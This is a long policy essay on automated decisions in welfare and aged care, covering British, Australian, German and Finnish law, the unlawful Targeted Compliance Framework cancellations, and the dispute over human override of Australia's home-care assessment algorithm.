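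The rules in the other two systems would apply more directly to the model itself. The Canadian Directive covers assessments related to an administrative decision, which seems to include a prediction that a claim is wrong. If the DWP were in the EU, it could not use the AI Act's exception for preparatory work, because the model profiles claimants. It would still be arguable whether choosing a claim for review counts as evaluating eligibility under point 5(a). Point 5(a) has no exemption for fraud detection, unlike the neighbouring point on credit scoring.

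The department is right that an official's decision protects claimants from losing money just because a model flagged them, provided that they answer and the official reads what they send. But the critics are right that it does not change whom the model flags. An official who clears a 63-year-old's claim cannot tell from her documents whether the model would have flagged her at 30. Someone at the DWP has to compare selections and error rates across age groups to find that out, and also needs the authority to change the model or switch it off.

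## When the law lets the computer decide

The DWP promises that its staff will decide every case the model selects, but British benefits law does not generally require this. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make almost any benefit decision that an official could make for the minister. Australia has a similar law. Germany and Finland also permit fully automated benefit decisions, but only in cases that need no individual judgement.

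### Whose decision it is

Under section 2, the decision may come from an official or from "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". If a contractor is allowed to make the decision, the contractor's computer may make it too. Parliament has added new benefits to the section as it created them, so it now covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit, Personal Independence Payment and the new state pension. The section applies equally to awards and refusals, and to simple calculations and judgements about a person's circumstances.

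The DWP has said it does not fully use this power. It told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it makes no automated decisions and uses automation only to replace rules-based processing steps (*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, 2021). In practice, there can be little difference between automating those steps and automating the decision. If software works out Vera's income, applies the rate and drafts the letter, the official may make the decision just by pressing a button.

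Section 2 also leaves older limits on official power in place. An agency acts unlawfully if it fetters its discretion, which means following a fixed rule where the law gives it a choice. Suppose the law lets Vera's agency choose whether to recover an overpayment, but its software always recovers the whole sum. The computer was allowed to take the decision, but nobody considered whether she should repay less or nothing. Counsel warns that, despite section 2, using such systems without human oversight could be unlawful fettering or unlawful delegation of the decision.

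Australia's version is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, describes its two parts. The first lets the Secretary, the head of the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to be used for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. The second provides that a decision made by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Lawyers call this a deeming clause because it requires courts to treat something as true whether or not it is.

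The clause protects claimants as well as the department. If a program refuses Vera's claim, the refusal legally counts as the Secretary's, so the Secretary is responsible for it and Vera can appeal as if an official had signed it.

However, section 6A does not make a wrong decision lawful. It was in force throughout Robodebt, and the debts based on averaged income were still unlawful. The section also gives officials no specific power to override the program, so they have to correct mistakes through the ordinary review rules.

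### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian tax case from 2018 shows why it can matter for a statute to say that a computer's decision is a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official in Hobart discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter and sent it on 8 December without the official having read it. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, and that this sum included interest. The official later testified that the reference to interest should not have been there, and that he had not thought he had the authority to cancel so much, although he did have it.

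Pintarich paid the full sum on the last permitted day. The tax office later told him it had made a mistake, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. He argued that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed that the tax office's letter to Mr Pintarich, read naturally, said his payment would settle the whole debt. He still lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached the conclusion it expressed.

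Justice Kerr, who dissented, accepted that decisions usually involve both elements. But he thought a person could make a decision without any explicit mental engagement, or one that differed from what the person intended. Pintarich had no warning that the letter was anything other than the result of his discussions. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success.

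The case involved an official who used a template carelessly, so a court might reason differently about a system that an agency had designed to decide claims. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision". But if courts applied the majority's test strictly to benefits, and no deeming clause existed, an agency could go back on an automated award or waiver by saying that nobody had decided it. A claimant whom software had refused might also have no "decision" to appeal, because no official had thought about her claim.

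Section 6A closes both gaps for Australian social security. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink and pays the benefits, still cited it in its staff manual in early 2026. But where the law requires someone to weigh a person's circumstances, treating the computer's result as the Secretary's decision does not mean that anyone has weighed them.

### When the law changed and the software did not

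Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) ran into this problem with the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of penalties for unemployed people who do not meet the requirements of their benefit, such as applying for a certain number of jobs or attending appointments. DEWR is responsible for the policy, Services Australia decides on the financial penalties, and outside employment service providers supervise most of the job seekers. A largely automated computer system has supported the framework since it began in 2018.

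A provider records a demerit when it thinks someone has missed a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If it finds that she is, she enters the Penalty Zone. Her next failure costs her a week's payment, and the one after that costs two weeks'. After a third, she loses the benefit, waits four weeks and has to apply again.

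Before imposing one of these penalties, a Services Australia officer speaks to the job seeker and decides whether she had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the Secretary to impose the penalty if the job seeker had no such excuse. When an officer rejected her excuse for a third failure and recorded that decision on the computer, the software cancelled her payment. The automation matched the law because nothing was left to decide once the officer had rejected the excuse.

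In April 2022 Parliament replaced "must" with "may". An officer who rejected the excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The official explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Her excuse may be poor, but taking away her income for a month would serve little purpose.

Nobody changed the software, so it kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded the failure. The officers did not consider the new question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found these cancellations unlawful. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of his office's two reports on the framework, describes how two large agencies missed a one-word change that one of them had asked for.

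DEWR saw the amendment as legal support for what it was already doing. When it sent a draft to Services Australia in April 2021, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. They met within days, and DEWR then confirmed by email that it expected no changes to policy or processes. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

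Inside DEWR, the policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said that the amendments had never been designed to support automated decisions. Routine quality checks missed the error because staff at both agencies assumed that the automatic cancellations followed the law.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR about something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to seek formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped them in September. But he thought that by March it knew enough to act and instead left job seekers to bear the risk.

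#### What the missing step was worth

According to the second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. An officer might have weighed such circumstances before cancelling the payment.

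DEWR went back through the 964 cases to identify people who would have kept their benefit if someone had properly exercised the discretion that the software skipped. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 of them, or 68%. Reviewers working from old files may have given some people the benefit of the doubt, but the result suggests that officers would often have decided against cancelling a payment even after rejecting the person's excuse.

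By the same date, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,450 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. Anyone who had also lost money in other ways, such as by borrowing to pay the rent, had to make a further claim. The Ombudsman considered it unfair to make people search for evidence from up to three years earlier to prove the effects of the agencies' mistake.

Before each of these cancellations, an officer had spoken to the job seeker and made a real judgement about her excuse, so a manager could truthfully have said that there was a human in the loop. But the law required answers to two questions. The officer answered only the first, and the computer was designed to treat that answer as the answer to both.

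The known cases may be only part of the problem. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under a different section of the Act, and cited a newspaper analysis that estimated illegal cancellations had affected more than 300,000 people. He did not investigate that figure. A review that Deloitte finished for DEWR in June 2025 concluded that nobody could give an assurance about the integrity of the computer system's decisions.

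In *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the first report. It also accepted those addressed to it in the second. The government then set aside A$44 million, largely for "human decision-makers" who would look at people's individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

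On 19 October 2026 DEWR announced that cancellations would start again a week later. In Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), five organisations on DEWR's advisory group for the framework objected that the department had not answered their questions about fairness and lawfulness. They also doubted that the agencies had enough staff to take the extra calls. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the penalties have since resumed.

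### Limits in German and Finnish law

Section 6A allows computers to be used for any social security decision and leaves the agency to judge which decisions are suitable, whereas German and Finnish law set limits in advance.

Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, provided that another law authorises them and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, which is room to make an evaluation that courts will largely respect. With that authorisation, an agency could automate decisions under a rule that it "must" pay people over 67, but not under a rule that it "may" waive a debt.

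Benefits come under a separate code with looser wording. An agency may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts that the person reports and that the automated process would otherwise miss. Suppose Vera writes in a comment box that her employer never reported her last year's wages. The agency cannot ignore the comment and calculate her pension from the wage register alone. In practice, it needs a way to send her file to an official.

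Finland adopted general rules on automated decisions in 2023. An authority may automate a case if it has determined beforehand that nothing in the case calls for individual judgement. If something does, an official can assess that part and leave the rest to the software. The software must apply rules people have written in advance based on the law, which excludes a model that learns its own criteria from past cases.

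Finnish law also adds several safeguards:

- The authority must document the rules, test the system and adopt a formal decision before using it. Varma's published decision on old-age pensions is an example.
- The person must be told that the decision was automated.
- She must be able to ask for a free reconsideration by a human being, unless the decision gave her everything she asked for and affects nobody else.

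Under Germany's general rule, the legal basis for automating the Australian cancellations would have ended the day Parliament changed "must" to "may". Someone would still have had to notice, and lawyers and policy staff in Berlin could have misunderstood each other in the same way. But a lawyer who reads a bill with that rule in mind has a reason to ask what the computer does. The Finnish rules would also have given outsiders a chance to notice, since anyone could have compared the published decision with the amended Act.

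Neither the German nor the Finnish approach keeps all judgement out of the software. Programmers still have to make vague terms such as "left the job" precise. German lawyers usually treat such a term as having one correct meaning in each case, which a court can check, so the ban on automating discretion does not necessarily cover it. In Finland, the authority itself decides which situations need individual attention, and it may fail to think of some.

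Australia's courts have not settled which decisions a computer may make. In guidance for agencies, the Ombudsman says it is unclear whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises them not to automate any discretion without independent legal advice.

### The case for full automation

Some decisions are better made without an official. Whether a claimant has reached pension age depends on their date of birth, and having an official check it adds delay and another chance of error. HWL Ebsworth lists speed, consistency and reliability with large amounts of data among the advantages of automation.

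The Finnish Centre for Pensions' four-day average for old-age pensions shows how quickly agencies can pay a largely rule-based benefit. The average also includes cases that were not fully automated, so the speed is not due to automation alone. Still, a Texan who has waited months for a Medicaid decision might reasonably prefer an automated one.

The argument about consistency is also strong, and the Australian framework supports it. Human providers recorded the demerits, and their decisions were often poor. When DEWR checked the failures they had recorded between July 2022 and July 2024, it removed almost one in five. The Dutch grant officials who gave a girl less because she could sew were also exercising discretion. A program at least applies the same test to everyone, and when it is wrong, its owner can correct all the affected cases together.

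Software can also award a benefit that nobody has claimed. A person may not know she qualifies, or may find the form too difficult, even though the state already holds all the facts it needs. The British woman whose housing benefit never started because a computer prompt was not sent did not need an official to judge her circumstances.

Automating easy awards could give claimants more human attention. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and its officials spend 12 minutes on each, or 200 hours. If software can safely award 800 of them, the same officials have an hour for each of the remaining 200, provided the agency doesn't cut their jobs.

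#### Refusals and cuts

These arguments are weaker when the software refuses, reduces or stops a payment. The state's records can often show that someone meets the conditions for a pension. But penalising someone for missing an appointment also requires evidence that she had no good reason, and a file that doesn't mention a reason proves very little.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the Penalty Zone. Its officers overturned 27% of them after speaking to the job seeker. If the officers were right, software that imposed penalties from the providers' records alone would have wrongly penalised people about 4,900 times.

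The Ombudsman also reports why officers rejected the providers' findings. In 21% of cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another 21%, the person had been confused about the requirement and had, for instance, gone to the right appointment at the wrong time. In 7% there had been no failure, because the person had done what was asked or had never received proper notice. Although people made the original mistakes, faster software would have worked from the same faulty records, without any of this information.

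An agency could collect some of the missing facts online, for example by asking whether the person was ill and letting her upload a doctor's note. This would help people who know what is relevant and can explain it, but others may not realise that a fact matters until someone asks. In a three-month period in 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed could not meet the requirements in their job plans, and in about 60% of those cases the main reason was information they had not disclosed before. The Ombudsman's staff, who reviewed examples of these assessments, thought the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves. Interviews have this weakness too, but an officer can ask follow-up questions.

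Wrongful refusals can also stay hidden, because the agency may hear of one only if the person realises it was wrong and challenges it. An agency can test automated awards by checking a random sample, and it should do the same for refusals instead of relying on complaints to reveal mistakes.

Software can refuse a claim or end a benefit without an official's signature when the deciding fact is in a reliable record, the law leaves no choice, and the person can easily get an official to review the decision. For example, someone of 50 who applies for a pension payable from 67 does not qualify, unless the recorded date of birth is wrong. Ending a child's benefit at the legal age limit is similarly simple.

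Kela automatically refuses social assistance when no bank statements have arrived. This is harder to defend, because the software cannot determine why they are missing, just as MiDAS could not determine why questionnaires went unanswered. An agency that wants to automate such refusals could have an official phone the applicant first, or let the software reopen the claim without a new application when the missing documents arrive.

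### Proposals in Australia and New Zealand

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended reforming the law on automated decisions. Australia's Attorney-General's Department began work on a framework for the whole federal government and has published a consultation paper. The framework was still unfinished in August 2025, when the Ombudsman issued his first report.

Waiting for the Attorney-General's planned protections has already delayed another safeguard. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also ordered DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework for job seekers, covering matters such as natural justice, bias and accessibility. DEWR drafted one, then put it aside to avoid conflict with the Attorney-General's plans. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, job seekers had neither set of protections. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have issued its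 own rules and revised them later if necessary.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled Australians' care and support, will raise a harder version of the question of judgement. In April 2026 the government announced that it would stop admitting people on the basis of certain diagnoses alone, as Asia Today, a Korean newspaper, reported. Applicants will instead have a standardised assessment of how much their disability affects their daily lives. The changes need legislation and are due to begin in 2027. The government wants to cut the number of participants from more than 760,000 to about 600,000.

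A record can contain a diagnosis, but the effect of a disability on someone's life has to be evaluated. Two people with the same condition may need very different help if one lives with a healthy partner and the other lives alone. If the law let a computer make that evaluation, a deeming clause could make the agency legally responsible for the result, but it could not show that the standard questions had captured what mattered about the person. With so many people expected to lose their place, most of the errors that hurt applicants would be wrongful refusals, and the case for automation is weakest for refusals.

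In New Zealand, the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill was due for its first reading on 29 May 2026. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026), the opposition Green Party said the bill would permit automated decisions on any benefit matter. The party's spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, argued that a computer cannot weigh what a whānau, or extended family, needs to put food on the table that week.

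This is an opponent's description, and the objection applies to some decisions much more than others. A computer can raise every pension by the annual percentage without knowing anything about the pensioner's family. Deciding on an emergency payment for food requires someone to understand what has gone wrong at home and what would happen if the state refused. A power as broad as the Greens describe would cover both decisions. Unless Parliament wrote a limit into the bill, claimants would depend on the ministry to keep officials in charge of the second kind.

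## What a reviewer must know and be able to change

Suppose New Zealand's ministry did keep officials in charge of emergency payments. The official handling a request might see only a recommended answer, have two minutes to consider it, or need a manager's permission to disagree. She would formally make each decision but could do little for a family whose circumstances the software had misread. It is easier to establish whether she could open the file and change the result than whether her involvement was "meaningful", which lawyers can dispute at length.

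### Conditions that an outsider can check

European law and guidance suggest five things that a reviewer needs.

| What the reviewer needs | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Access to the inputs and reasons | Open a decided case and see whether she could view the data, the person's own account and the grounds for the result |
| Competence | Ask what training she has had, and have her explain a result in her own words |
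| Time | Divide her working hours by the number of cases she handles |
| Authority to depart from the result | Read the rules, then see whether the software accepts a different answer from her |
| No penalty for doing so | Look at her targets and appraisals, and at how much extra work it takes to disagree |

The sources stress different conditions. The EU guidelines on Article 22 focus on authority and competence, and say the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper adds freedom from reprisal. In a 2025 consultation on how organisations should arrange human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority paid more attention to working conditions, such as time pressure and confusing screens. The AI Act does not say how much time a reviewer should have.

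An agency could satisfy the guidelines on paper by giving a well-trained official full power to change results, but still assign her 200 proposed refusals a day. In a seven-hour day, she would have about two minutes for each. That may be long enough to confirm a date of birth, but not to phone an employer about a missing payslip.

Extra work can penalize officials for disagreeing with the software, even if nobody reprimands them. If agreeing takes one click, and disagreeing takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, an official with a daily target has a good reason to agree.

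A reviewer who meets one condition well still cannot review a decision properly if another is missing. For example, a nurse who has spent an afternoon with a patient cannot help him if she has no way to override the software's decision. Assessors in Australia's home care system have been in roughly this position since November 2025.

### How Australia sets a person's level of home care

Support at Home is the Australian government's home care programme for older people. It began on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act came into force. The health department sets each person's funding with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire connected to two algorithms.

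An assessor first interviews the person, usually face to face but by telephone in about 24% of assessments. Officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor records what the person can do and what help they already have. Where necessary, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, covering areas such as mobility, memory and depression.

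The classification algorithm then places the person at one of eight funding levels, or classifies her as needing a more basic programme or as ineligible. *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, describes how it works. The algorithm first assesses what the person can do for herself, then how well her existing help meets her needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of others in a similar position. The second algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits for the money.

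Australia's aged care funding levels run from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level. A wrong priority can also do harm. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

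An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the level, but by law must approve the one the algorithm produced. Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked the department what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary there, replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool as they were trained to. By her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

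The assessor can type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm uses only the structured answers. Suppose a woman's daughter cooks for her every day and is about to move abroad. If the form asks only whether someone cooks for her now, the algorithm will treat that need as met. The assessor can mention the move in her notes and use them later to write a support plan, which sets out the services the woman should receive. But the plan has to fit within a budget that the algorithm calculated without the notes.

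### Why assessors lost the override

The department began building prototypes of the tool in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial of an earlier version, in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the tool's result. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance also promised assessors an override.

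In 2023 a larger trial collected 22,002 assessments of real people. The department asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry's review, which is among the released papers, mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The consultants thought it prudent to run the system this way for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. Their work did not cover whether it would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

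Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The department planned to give assessors the final rules in a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

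In its talking points, the department argued that Rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level and leaves no room to assign a different one. This explains why an assessor must accept the result, but it doesn't justify the restriction, because the government writes the rules.

The stronger justification is consistency. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors nationally put about 20–25% of people on level 4, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He added that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

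The regional figures support his case. Some places have older and sicker populations, but this seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people can also leave a budget unspent when no care worker is available. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, later similarly blamed underspending in the new programme on providers' limited capacity.

### Reviews, a bill and a referral route

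An older person can ask the department to review their level within 28 days of receiving the decision. By about June 2026, the department had received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments that year, so only a small minority of people seem to have asked for a review. Others may have been satisfied, too ill to complain, or unable to tell why they had been given their level.

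The department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June. It changed the decision in 132 cases and confirmed it in 92, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The other 65 cases are unexplained. Of the 224 decisions it either changed or confirmed, the department changed 59%. This figure does not measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review and an assessor may have entered the wrong answer. The rule on levels presumably binds the reviewer too, so she may be able to help only if she finds an answer to correct.

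The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very fast, needed care. On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, but they also see whether the care is sufficient.

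On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored it with Senator Pocock and the opposition Coalition, and One Nation also voted for it. The governing Labor Party voted against it. Wallace acknowledged in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* that the bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives. The bill would also require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to be reassessed if they thought the algorithm had got their case wrong.

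In July the government announced a narrower remedy, which lets assessors refer a case to the department if the result does not seem to match a complex set of needs. Assessors can change the system's inputs under this arrangement, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people to complain about aged care, called the remedy "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer route of appeal.

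#### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported him in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In *What if the computer is wrong* (2025), he had already urged agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. He published that report less than two months before the department launched an assessment system whose results its own delegates could not change.

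His report on the tool appeared on 26 October. He concluded that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably, and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness and consistency. According to Orange City Life, he also thought the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and might still not understand them.

Anderson's main recommendation, out of ten, was to change the law so that a delegate could replace the algorithm's result with her own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its process for complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Anderson also called for a wider review of the legislation, an independent clinical evaluation, clearer information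 about how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits.

He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people had received an incorrect result. His findings therefore concern how the department designed, explained and supervised the system, and don't establish that assessors would set better levels.

In March, Rae said the tool was "doing a good job", but in October he and the health minister, Mark Butler, accepted that the system "isn't always getting it right". They promised an independent review of how the algorithms set levels and priorities, with a published report in the first half of 2027. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

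A Senate committee went further in November, when its interim report on Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor could then correct the result before the person received it, so the person would not have to challenge it.

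### How the assessors fare against the conditions

Assessors have good access to the inputs because they collect them. Even over the telephone, an assessor can ask why someone gave a certain answer. The delegate mainly works from the record, so she depends on how well the assessor filled it in.

Access to the reasons is much worse. In October 2025 an official wrote in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. In the same email, the official explained that the published rules covered only the algorithm's first two layers and left out the regression equations, which determine how much weight each compounding factor gets. A year later the Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department explained more.

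The official and the Ombudsman may both be right. An expert who has the equations can work through them, but an assessor who has never seen them cannot tell what produced the result. In an invented example, a man has 36 points after the first two layers, memory loss adds 3, frequent falls add 2, and the next level begins at 40. He reaches the higher level with 41 points, but without the falls he would have 39 and miss it. An assessor who knew this would check the answer about falls with particular care. A reviewer needs this kind of information to find a mistake.

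The department published more about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the programme began. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. Publishing the exact thresholds could let a sympathetic assessor adjust an answer to move someone over one. An audit of the answers could catch that, whereas keeping the equations secret makes honest checking harder along with manipulation.

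It is unclear whether all the assessors are qualified for their work. The department says it values their qualifications and depends on their clinical judgement. But it had not verified that all of them held the clinical qualifications their work required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of The Guardian's report on the investigation. It had also not ensured that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts.

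The department needs to verify qualifications whether or not it restores the override. Someone without clinical training might use the override badly, but the same person already supplies the answers that determine the result. If she misjudges a man's memory, the algorithm will calculate his level from her mistake.

Having enough time seems to be the easiest condition for assessors to meet. Their interviews can last up to three hours, far longer than most benefit officials spend on a claim. The delegate needs less time than the assessors because she only has to confirm that they used the tool properly.

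The system fails completely on authority over the funding level. Assessors can correct an answer and help to plan the care, and delegates can ask for an error to be corrected within 42 days of the decision. But neither can change a level that is plainly wrong even though every answer is accurate. The July referral route lets assessors raise such a case with the department, but not decide it.

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably still apply despite the delegate's signature, because she lacks the authority to change the result. The assessor's long interview would not necessarily prevent Article 22 from applying either, because the assessor gathers the evidence but the algorithm alone turns it into a funding level.

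An assessor who disagrees with the result but cannot override it also has a reason to change the answers. She might describe a woman's walking as slightly worse than it is to get her the right level. This would help the woman, but it would leave a false record and hide the disagreement from anyone trying to improve the algorithm. An open override would at least show that the assessor thought the answers were right and the result was wrong.

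It is less clear whether assessors face a penalty for disagreeing. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to raise any improper use with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational". An assessor might still feel pressure if her employer's contract depended on the department's goodwill, but monitoring is reasonable when the rules limit what an override can be used for.

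The department's monitoring was also one-sided. It planned to track assessors who used the override outside the rules, but its officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. The department said it would also monitor the algorithm's outcomes and welcome feedback, but the Ombudsman found that it made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

### What an override would cost in consistency

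The algorithm gives the same level to any two people with the same answers. This helps people who would otherwise have had an unusually strict assessor. But two people with the same answers can still need different amounts of care, as the case of the woman whose daughter is moving abroad shows. An override could correct the result when the algorithm wrongly treats such people alike.

An override also creates new mistakes. Suppose the algorithm puts 1,000 people on level 4, of whom 900 belong there and 100 need level 5. Assessors who can raise the level correctly raise 60 of the 100, but also wrongly raise 45 of the 900, or 5%. That leaves 40 people too low and 45 too high, so the override reduces the number of wrong levels from 100 to 85. If assessors wrongly raised 10% of the 900, there would be 130 wrong levels, more than the algorithm produced on its own. In this example, the override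 reduces errors only if assessors wrongly raise fewer than about 6.7% of the 900.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious. A man whose level is too low may go without help washing, while one whose level is too high gets some money he does not need. A government could reasonably accept setting several people's levels too high to avoid setting one person's too low.

But raising 105 people in the example to a higher level would cost about A$1 million a year, because the average gap between levels is a little under A$10,000. About A$430,000 of that would go to people who did not need the higher level. The department says aged care funding is limited, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of support at the end of June. Unless the budget grew, giving some people higher levels would make others wait longer.

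The cost of overrides depends partly on whether assessors can lower the tool's result as well as raise it. Aged Care Insite describes the Senate bill as applying where the tool has understated someone's needs or priority. If assessors can only raise the result, they can't cut anyone's care, but their overrides can only add to the total cost. If they can also lower it, overrides could save money on people the algorithm had placed too high, but frail people could lose care because an assessor wrongly thought they could manage with less.

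The example depends mainly on the error rates of the algorithm and the assessors, and nobody has published a good estimate of either for the current system. The department cites the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones as evidence for the algorithm. But according to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman pointed out that the department held its trials and consultations before the tool and the law took their present form. Experiments on how well reviewers catch software's mistakes give some idea of what to expect from assessors, but they don't show how accurate these particular assessors would be.

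### Recording reasons and auditing overrides

The old system's main fault was that different assessors gave similar people different packages and nobody corrected it. Letting assessors override funding levels would not have to bring that back if the department required a reason for each override and checked how assessors used them. The software already prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result in one of the permitted situations, and the department already tracks those overrides. The department could extend both practices to funding levels.

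A useful reason for disagreeing with the algorithm states a fact about the person and explains why the algorithm missed it. "Daughter who provides all meals leaves in March" meets that test, but "clinical judgement" does not. Entering the reason should take a few minutes at most, since a long form would make disagreeing more work for assessors than agreeing.

The department could then look for patterns in the overrides. Suppose assessors across the country override 4% of levels, but those at one organisation override 20%. The organisation may serve sicker people, or its assessors may be too generous. To find out, the department could have other clinicians reassess a sample of the organisation's clients without knowing which level the algorithm or the first assessor chose.

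If the overrides instead cluster around a medical condition, and assessors everywhere make them, the algorithm is probably at fault. This pattern might have revealed the problem with motor neurone disease sooner. The separate pathway helps people with that diagnosis, but someone with a rarer illness that progresses just as fast may have to wait until enough families complain. An assessor with the power to override the algorithm could help the first such patient she met, and her written reason would give the designers something to act on.

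Auditors should also reassess some people whose level the assessor did not change. An assessor who never disagrees with the algorithm may have had easy cases, or she may have stopped checking. If auditors examined only the overrides, assessors would learn that accepting its result was the safest choice.

The cost would be modest. If assessors overrode 4% of 200,000 assessments a year, reassessing one in ten of those 8,000 overrides for three hours each would take 2,400 hours, or about one and a half full-time posts. Reassessing a similar sample of cases where assessors left the level unchanged would double that. Travel and management would add to the cost, but the total would be small for a programme that pays a single person up to A$78,106 a year.

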